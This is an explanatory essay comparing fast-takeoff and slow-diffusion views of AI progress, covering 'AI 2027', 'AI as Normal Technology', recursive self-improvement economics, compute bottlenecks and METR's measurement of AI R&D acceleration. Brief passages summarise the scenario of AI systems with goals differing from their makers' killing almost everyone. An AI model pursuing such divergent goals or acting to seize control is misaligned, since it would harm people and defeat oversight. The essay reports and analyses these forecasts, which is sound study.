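# Fast takeoff or slow institutional change: two pictures of AI progress, and whether newcomers can still influence it

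## The two pictures of AI progress and the terms they use

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from matching people at most intellectual work to far surpassing them. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last, how soon the rest of society would feel it and whether it will happen at all. Some expect AI systems to improve themselves so quickly that years of progress fall within months. Others expect AI to change the world over decades, only as fast as firms, laws and habits adapt. Which view is right affects who can still influence the outcome. Late entrants are people, groups or states that start trying to shape a technology after it is in wide use or its first rules are set. They would have decades to do so in a slow transition and perhaps a few months in a fast one. They also have to deal with lock-in, which is when early choices have become too hard to reverse.

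Two texts from April 2025 frame the present debate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to do AI research. By March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a system that writes code better than any person, and by September it has one that does AI research better than any person. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, described the rest of the plot on the podcast AXRP (*50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Superintelligence arrives about a year after the automation of coding, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots. The story has two endings. If the race with China continues, AI systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended kill almost everyone in 2030. If the company slows down for a few months and changes its methods, the systems serve human aims, though Lifland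 admits that this ending needs a lot of luck. He and his co-authors presented the story as plausible. When they published it, 2027 was close to the single most likely year in their forecasts, though they did not present it as their median date.

Twelve days later, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy and society over decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, with controlling AI making up a growing share of human work. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent, and they reject fast takeoff outright. They call this future their median outcome but give no probabilities. They do not try to predict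 what comes after it, and compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have foreseen computers.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors write mostly about capability, which is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Narayanan and Kapoor write mostly about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, public bodies and daily life, including the reorganisation it requires. They distinguish diffusion from invention and innovation, which a reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell illustrates with legal work: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

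Institutions are the laws, agencies, firms, professions and settled practices that decide how a technology is used. For Narayanan and Kapoor, they set the pace of change, but in *AI 2027* they mostly respond late. According to a side note in *AI 2027*, Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided and too far out of the loop to stop OpenBrain, so only the White House could.

Each text combines a forecast with a choice of what to measure and what to do about it. Narayanan and Kapoor are open about this and call their thesis a description, a prediction and a prescription. The two camps' different framings make them hard to reconcile even when they agree on facts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recall that the *AI 2027* side keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a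 defect. They reply that writing such scenarios only makes sense within the other worldview, since the outcome depends on political and institutional choices that nobody has made yet.

### Where the idea of a takeoff comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good published the core argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems.

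In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on a blog about how sudden such an explosion would be. Yudkowsky thought a single system might get far ahead of everyone else in a very short time. Hanson expected broader, more gradual progress, with uploaded human brains as the first human-level AIs. Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's version less relevant.

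Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, supplied much of the vocabulary in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group guide to the chapter on speed, *Superintelligence 6*, gives his equation: the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The equation is more a definition than a theory, but it shows where people can disagree. An AI that works on its own successor adds optimization power, and whether growth then accelerates depends on how fast recalcitrance rises.

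Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the gradualist side in 2018 with his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He reasoned that a worse version of any technology is easier to build and therefore comes earlier, and that a worse version of a very powerful AI would still be enormously useful. He concluded that the world should be in upheaval well before the most powerful systems exist. He named nuclear weapons as the biggest historical exception to this pattern. According to Alexander, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

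### How long, how smooth, and measured in what

People who say "fast takeoff" may mean that the transition is short, that it includes sudden jumps, or that some particular thing changes quickly. Treating these as one claim causes much of the confusion in the debate.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration alone. In his scheme, as described in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Most writers now call a takeoff fast if it lasts months or less, and many would also call the roughly one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* fast, although it is moderate in Bostrom's scheme. Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, expects a slower takeoff than the one it depicts. On AXRP he gave a median of two years from an AI that automates coding to superintelligence, with a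 one-in-five chance that it takes longer than about ten.

Such numbers depend on which milestones mark the start and end of takeoff. Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project counts a system as superintelligent when it is ahead of the best human by twice as much as the best human is ahead of the median human. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a much looser term. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as a system that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observes that forecasters with the very shortest timelines tend to use a less demanding definition, which lengthens the takeoff they appear to predict because they start measuring earlier.

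The length of a takeoff doesn't determine whether progress is discontinuous, meaning that it jumps well above the earlier trend. Progress can be extremely quick without such a jump. Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The comparison describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. Alexander and others had been calling that kind of forecast a "slow takeoff", which Davidson considers, with some justification, a misnomer.

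*AI 2027* belongs in the same category. The key measure in its story is how much faster OpenBrain's researchers make algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods for building AI, than they would without AI assistants.

| Date in the story | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027, with the older system | 2 times |
| January 2027, with its successor | 3 times |
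| March 2027 | 4 times |
| August 2027 | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times |

The multiplier takes most of a year to double at first. Between March and August it doubles about every two months, and then it doubles again within a month. Each research breakthrough in the story follows from the extra labour that earlier systems supplied, so the multiplier grows faster and faster without a sudden jump. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that half of past AI progress came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so quadrupling the speed of algorithmic work only about doubles the overall speed of progress. In September, 300,000 copies thinking at 50 times human speed raise the rate of algorithmic progress by no more than a factor of 50, because there are too few chips to run all the experiments they could design. Computing power is then the bottleneck, the scarce input that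 limits the whole process however much the other inputs grow.

In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay both teams wrote together for Asterisk in late 2025, the *AI 2027* side describes the progress it expects as "continuous, but rapid". This seems to conflict with *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote Narayanan (2026) gave to machine-learning researchers in July 2026, in which he said his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for instance through recursive self-improvement. By discontinuity he means a point after which AI's effects stop resembling those of earlier technologies. Lifland and his co-authors think the world could reach such a point without a break in the capability trend, so someone who waits for a visible break before worrying could be waiting for the wrong signal.

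The most important choice is what to measure, and Christiano proposed world economic output. On his test, a takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years takes annual growth of about 19%, and doubling in one year takes 100%. At a more ordinary 3% a year, output needs about 23 years to double. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore be by far the fastest economic growth in history. The test is only about whether people would get a few years of that growth before it became faster still.

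AI Impacts, a research group that studies precedents for AI, checked how often past growth would have failed the test, with Kokotajlo as corresponding author. The group searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over four times as many years. It found two candidates. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as four thousand. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, though records that old are sparse. Growth also sped up enormously during the Industrial Revolution, but with enough intermediate steps to count as slow.

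Yudkowsky objects that output may never register a takeoff. In exchanges with Christiano in 2021, he said he expected growth of around 5% a year to continue until a superintelligence kills everyone, with no boom in between. *AI 2027* does include a robot boom, but places it in 2028, the year after the leap in capability, so an observer who watched only output would notice the takeoff about a year late. Output also reflects prices, investment and accounting conventions, and a new technology can temporarily lower measured productivity while firms spend money on reorganising.

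In February 2026, Cotra proposed a measure meant to be closer to what people care about. Its baseline is the average rate at which scientists and engineers have improved physical technology over roughly the past twenty years, in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year.

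On the fast view, AI systems first improve their own software for some months while physical technology hardly changes. Then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or even days. On what Cotra calls the slow view, the feedback loop still exists, but robots must first learn to make the chips and machines that AI depends on. Physical technology then begins to speed up before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. She suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks hold neither view and expect no takeoff, because they think automated science will only make research modestly faster or stop it from slowing down.

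More broadly, she claims that this number underlies disagreements that seem to be about other things. For example, whether a country with a six-month lead in AI could dominate the others depends on whether six months gives it slightly better weapons or weapons centuries more advanced. People who agree that AGI is a few years away can disagree completely about that. Nobody keeps an index of progress across all physical technology, so for now the measure is more useful for stating a belief precisely than for checking it.

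AI forecasts can vary widely depending on the measure used. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Changing the wording of a question could shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. Neither date deserves much trust as a prediction, but the 69-year gap between them suggests that many of the people who build AI already expect diffusion to lag far behind capability.

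### Four combinations of capability and diffusion

Since capability and diffusion can each move fast or slowly, there are four ways to combine them.

*AI 2027* shows AI capabilities and their adoption both advancing fast. The fictional company OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its best system in July, hiring of new programmers almost stops, and a year later automated industry is expanding. Software engineering is the closest real example. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, have improved rapidly, and programmers have adopted them unusually quickly. But Narayanan argues that even in software, the slowest part of diffusion, reorganising the industry around the new tools, has not really started.

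In the first year of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, capability advanced fast but diffusion was slow. The models were far better at hard questions than earlier ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that hardly anyone was using them nearly a year after the first came out. That changed only when OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

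GPT-5 is an example of the reverse, slow capability progress with fast diffusion. Many people were disappointed by how little its abilities had improved. But it chose automatically between quick and slow reasoning, so users no longer had to find the better model in a menu, and use of reasoning rose sharply. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the release a success for this reason.

They cite air traffic control as an example of slow movement on both sides. It still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are now obvious. Some uses of AI may follow the same pattern. In his keynote, Narayanan presented measurements of models from three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy on test tasks rose sharply, but reliability, which includes getting the same task right every time and recovering safely from failure, rose by only five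 or ten percentage points. Operators of critical systems need reliability more than a high average score, so they have less reason to adopt AI than the accuracy gains suggest.

The main disagreement is over how long AI capabilities can improve quickly while diffusion stays slow. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is normal for a powerful technology and can last for decades. Lifland and his co-authors agree that this describes today's AI, but they expect it to end once AI can do nearly everything people do, including the work of adapting to AI.

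### Mathematics in 2026

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 are the hard case, because capability jumped while the economy barely changed. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, May 2026). On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the model had mostly received a single prompt per problem (*New Math from OpenAI*, October 2026). On the same day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which optimisation problems computers can solve even approximately. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers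 are distributed, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was written in a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed that check.

Both camps underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In Asterisk, they jointly predicted that AI systems would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that prediction proved wrong about a year after they published it. Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof was a collaboration, but a model that settles open problems from single prompts comes close to independent discovery.

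The results fit one claim in Narayanan's keynote, which he gave between the May result and the autumn ones, and challenge another. He argued that AI is much stronger where a machine can verify the answer, and formal proof is about as verifiable as intellectual work gets. He also argued that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, though he allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas such as Erdős's problems. The autumn proofs make that second claim harder to maintain. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

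The proofs leave the thesis about slow diffusion intact, for reasons partly specific to mathematics. Number theorists had long derived results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof secures those results but changes few calculations that anyone runs. The Unique Games Conjecture implies limits on what algorithms can do, which saves researchers from fruitless searches but gives firms no new product. These proofs count for almost nothing on Christiano's test or Cotra's yardstick until somebody builds on them. Narayanan and Kapoor had said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. That is reasonable, but it means that capability results of this kind cannot confirm their view either.

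In December 2026 the strongest public AI models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI. In the United States hiring has stalled, but unemployment stood at 4.0% in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

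## The argument for a fast takeoff

I. J. Good argued that a machine that can design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but this conclusion needs four further premises. First, AI has to take over most of the work of AI research. Second, better AI has to speed up that research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Third, shortages, for instance of chips, must not stop the process early. Fourth, the resulting systems must be good at things that matter outside the laboratory, not only at building more AI. Even if all four premises hold, the takeoff could take many years, because a process can keep speeding up and still be slow.

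### Can AI do most AI research?

AI already writes much of the code at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that write and edit whole files. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help.

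Writing code is only part of research, though, and the usual objection is that machines lack the judgement to choose what to work on. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, so they valued the invention of group theory more than the answers to any number of isolated conjectures. AI companies mostly want a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter. They can test a recipe by running it, and they will use one that works even if nobody can explain it. Patel concludes that answering thousands of well-posed questions, which AI now does superbly in mathematics, would be even more valuable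 in AI research.

His main example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers had already identified the key ingredient. On this account, the field lacked the persistence to try many combinations and the breadth to connect ideas from neighbouring areas, both of which current AI systems have in abundance.

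Patel came to this view recently. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that if a human-like learner was close, the companies' approach of training on checkable outcomes was doomed. By November 2026 he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months, and to reach superintelligence by 2030.

A critic on X, Cindy Wu, replied that someone has to define a measure before a machine can improve on it, and that finding measures a machine cannot game is most of the work of building AGI. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. These are sensible measures, but the comparison with mathematics is weaker than Patel suggests. A computer can check a finished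 proof with very little computation, while testing a new training method uses scarce chips, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Automating most AI research can speed it up only so much. If people must still do a tenth of the work, research can never go more than ten times faster, even if machines do the rest instantly. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, shows that AI research can keep accelerating without ever becoming fully automatic, provided the share that only people can do keeps shrinking fast enough. In his central estimate, that share falls by a factor of about 2.5 each time cumulative research effort doubles, much faster than his model requires. But he infers this from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which assumes that a research task's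 difficulty depends on its length. If some tasks are hard because they require judgement, the last few per cent could take much longer to automate than he estimates.

### When the loop sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses standard growth theory to work out the condition under which progress would accelerate if AI took over the research. The paper calls the result self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power.

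Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, written A. It doubles when a developer needs half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. They use elasticities to describe how A affects its own growth. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.3.

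Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. In what the economists call the self-feedback loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and in industries from farming to semiconductors this elasticity is well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research. The core feedback loop runs through the AI itself: higher efficiency gives more capable models, which then help to find further efficiency gains. Its strength is the product of the elasticities at those two steps. Adding the loops together gives the total elasticity, E:

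E = (self-feedback) + (efficiency to capability) × (capability to new efficiency)

Acceleration sustains itself when E is greater than one. As a hypothetical example, if the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4, 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises research output by 0.4%, then E is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.2. The two loops together pass the threshold, though neither would alone.

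The threshold is one because research output here means the monthly gain in efficiency. If the monthly gain doubles when efficiency doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the gain more than doubles, the percentage rate rises and the next doubling takes less time. If the gain grows by less than that, efficiency still improves, but the percentage rate falls and the next doubling takes longer.

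The size of E matters as much as whether it is above or below one. If research output grows as A to the power E, with E constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before.

| E | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 42 months | 20 years |
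| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 2 | half as long | less than a day | 2 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times more efficient. At E = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the one before, at a rate that means infinitely many would fit into about 93 months. At E = 2, they would fit into 24 months. No real technology improves without limit, so the formula must fail before that point is reached. Passing the threshold does not by itself make a takeoff fast, because at E = 1.2, which is well past it, the loop still needs almost six years for the thousandfold gain.

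The starting speed also matters. If a sudden supply of automated researchers cut the first doubling to one month, everything in the table would happen twelve times faster. Even at E = 0.8, where progress keeps slowing, the first five doublings would take about seven months and all ten about 20. A loop that eventually fizzles out could therefore still produce what most people would call a fast takeoff.

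### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use public data to estimate roughly how much gains in AI capability must raise research productivity to keep the loop going. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the human and computing inputs to research. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score. To sustain the loop, those seven points would have to triple research productivity, an increase of about 15% per point with continuous compounding.

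They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Early in that period, studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering, but later Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them nearly twelve times as productive.

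The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Research output also rises less than engineering speed, because research needs experiments as well as labour. The true average may therefore be below 9%. But the effect grew over the period measured, so the newest models may add more per point than the average. The economists think the gain is still rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

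The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One of the newer figures they collect, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, puts growth in efficiency at tenfold a year once it includes every stage of development. With that number and the same growth in inputs, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% gain is enough. But inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI on internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies should measure than for deciding whether the loop has taken off.

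Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, were more confident. They consider what would happen after AI has automated all AI research, if the number of chips stayed fixed. A company that has just trained a leading model could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies of it. They expect the copies to do as much thinking as millions of excellent human researchers, though perhaps not at first, since early systems may need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. Their rough estimate is that efficiency might then double every month or two, compared with roughly every six months when they wrote.

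Whether this pace would keep rising depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the returns are above one, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. Eth and Davidson find that AI software has probably been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown, and they put the returns between one and four. This is consistent with the 9% estimate because a more efficient model helps with only part of the research today, whereas in their scenario greater efficiency directly increases the number of researchers.

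Later estimates are generally lower. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found central values of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, but their ranges across the fields they studied extend from below one to above it, and they have little confidence in the data. Tadepalli's central figure is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He also sets a stricter standard, because he thinks that many weak researchers cannot replace an excellent one. Progress therefore requires AI to do more of the research tasks and to do each of them with less computing power. If it only learns new tasks, the same chips have to cover more work, and each task gets less computing power.

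In his simulations, both kinds of progress were fast enough 49% of the time. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the simulations only draw on the range of published estimates. A return of 1.07 would also produce a very slow explosion. In the long run of his model, each doubling of cumulative research would speed up progress by about 5%. At a return of four, the top of Eth and Davidson's range, each doubling would make progress eight times as fast.

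Even researchers who take a fast takeoff seriously doubt the most extreme versions. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed, informed by a model, that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Forecasters who know this literature well still disagree. In a debate Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

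### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, so automated researchers could run short of chips, as OpenBrain's do in *AI 2027*. Economists frame this objection as a question of substitution, asking whether cleverer researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well research labor can substitute for computing power. Computing power became much cheaper over that decade relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing power per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that the companies did respond this way, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above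 one means that more research labor can make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. The largest training runs had grown so much that an experiment of similar size had become more expensive relative to wages. In this version, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was about zero, meaning that extra researchers added nothing unless there were more experiments for them to run. Self-sustaining acceleration would then require progress to be so easy that human researchers alone could make it accelerate, which they find implausible.

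Their data are too limited to show which of the two results is right. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company can run never changed. This is a serious problem because the study is about what happens when that number changes.

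Eth and Davidson respond to the shortage of chips by arguing that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips could run more and more experiments. Training each new model can take months, but they argue that more efficient methods can shorten this too. This reasoning works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, but not if experiments have to be nearly as large as the best current models. In that case, better algorithms make the best models larger in effect, so the experiments have to grow with them and the number that the chips can run stays the same.

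The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. To escape the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the behaviour of large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size were always sufficient, companies could run a thousand times as many experiments, but the number would not keep growing after that. Patel's case for automated research also depends on this improvement, because AI research resembles mathematics when ideas can be checked with little compute.

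The record so far gives little support for a loop on fixed chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had mostly benefited large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this pattern, in which better algorithms help only while training runs keep growing, and capability stops rising if they don't. But they also give a reason to doubt that the pattern must continue. Companies have been expanding their training runs, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for different methods.

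In practice the number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop can push the total over the threshold when the software loop alone is too weak. But building chip factories and power stations takes time, so a takeoff that relied on the economic loop would probably be slower.

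### Why acceleration might be temporary

AI could also speed up research for a while and then run out of things it can improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would need half as much as before. Efficiency would have doubled, and it could not double again until somebody improved the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

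Natural limits have the same effect. A program that already gets half of the theoretical maximum out of its chips can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where testing is cheap, such as in making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw something like a spurt when it asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars.

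A spurt could still be very important, because a fast takeoff requires acceleration to last only until AI is far better than people. If AI research is already close to that point when a spurt begins, a few doublings may be enough. People who cite bottlenecks as an objection have to show that one would appear early, not just that every process eventually reaches its limits.

### From AI research to everything else

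An AI company could go through a software explosion that outsiders hardly notice. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability enters the feedback condition, so an AI that was excellent at reducing training costs but mediocre at everything else could sustain the feedback loop.

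For broad capability to accelerate too, efficiency gains must continue to carry over into it. To account for this, the economists add a term to the condition that is negative if each further 1% of efficiency improves broad capability by less than the last one did. If the two loops add up to 1.2 and this term is −0.3, the total for broad capability is 0.9. AI research would then keep accelerating while progress in AI's wider usefulness slowed. The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

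The main reason to expect such a gap is that useful work is often hard to check. Catalini, in *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, argues that once ideas are easy to generate, progress depends on finding out which are right. A computer can test a program immediately, but the results of a business strategy may take years to appear, and better AI does little to shorten the wait. Physical experiments have similar delays. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* suggests a lag of two to five years or more, partly because companies would first have to build ways of collecting slow and expensive feedback from the real world.

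Patel agrees that today's AI is narrow. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, but can't do the job of his video editor. But he argues that the methods AI researchers discover have tended to be general. They invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and producing images too. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for much else. GPT-6, though narrow, is better than GPT-3 at practically everything. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between those two models, and thinks that systems as general as people would follow.

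Data is a harder problem for him, because a better learning method does not supply the experience needed to learn a job. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared the data and model designs that researchers used between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than better model designs did. He is reassured that most of the gains from data came from filtering text better and generating it with AI, because AI researchers can do both without expertise in other fields. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it is less convincing for work such as running a company or caring for patients, where much of the relevant experience has never been written down.

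Cunningham and colleagues mention one way narrow progress could suddenly become broad. While trying to improve its test scores, an AI might discover a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. A system that used this method could learn an unfamiliar job largely by doing it, as people do, and would need far less of the missing data. The estimates of returns to research do not show how likely this is, because they measure how efficiently AI can do things it can already do.

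## What measurements show about AI speeding up AI research

Outsiders usually have to judge how much AI is speeding up AI research from public test scores and what engineers say about their own work. In 2026, Anthropic gave METR's evaluators eleven weeks of access to internal data. METR published its conclusions on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

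### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it judged them from the company's records.

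Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But as Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

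The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

A faster trend is also hard to tell from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one big step, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the same pace as before. The internal models make this reading much harder to defend because they continue the steeper line. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

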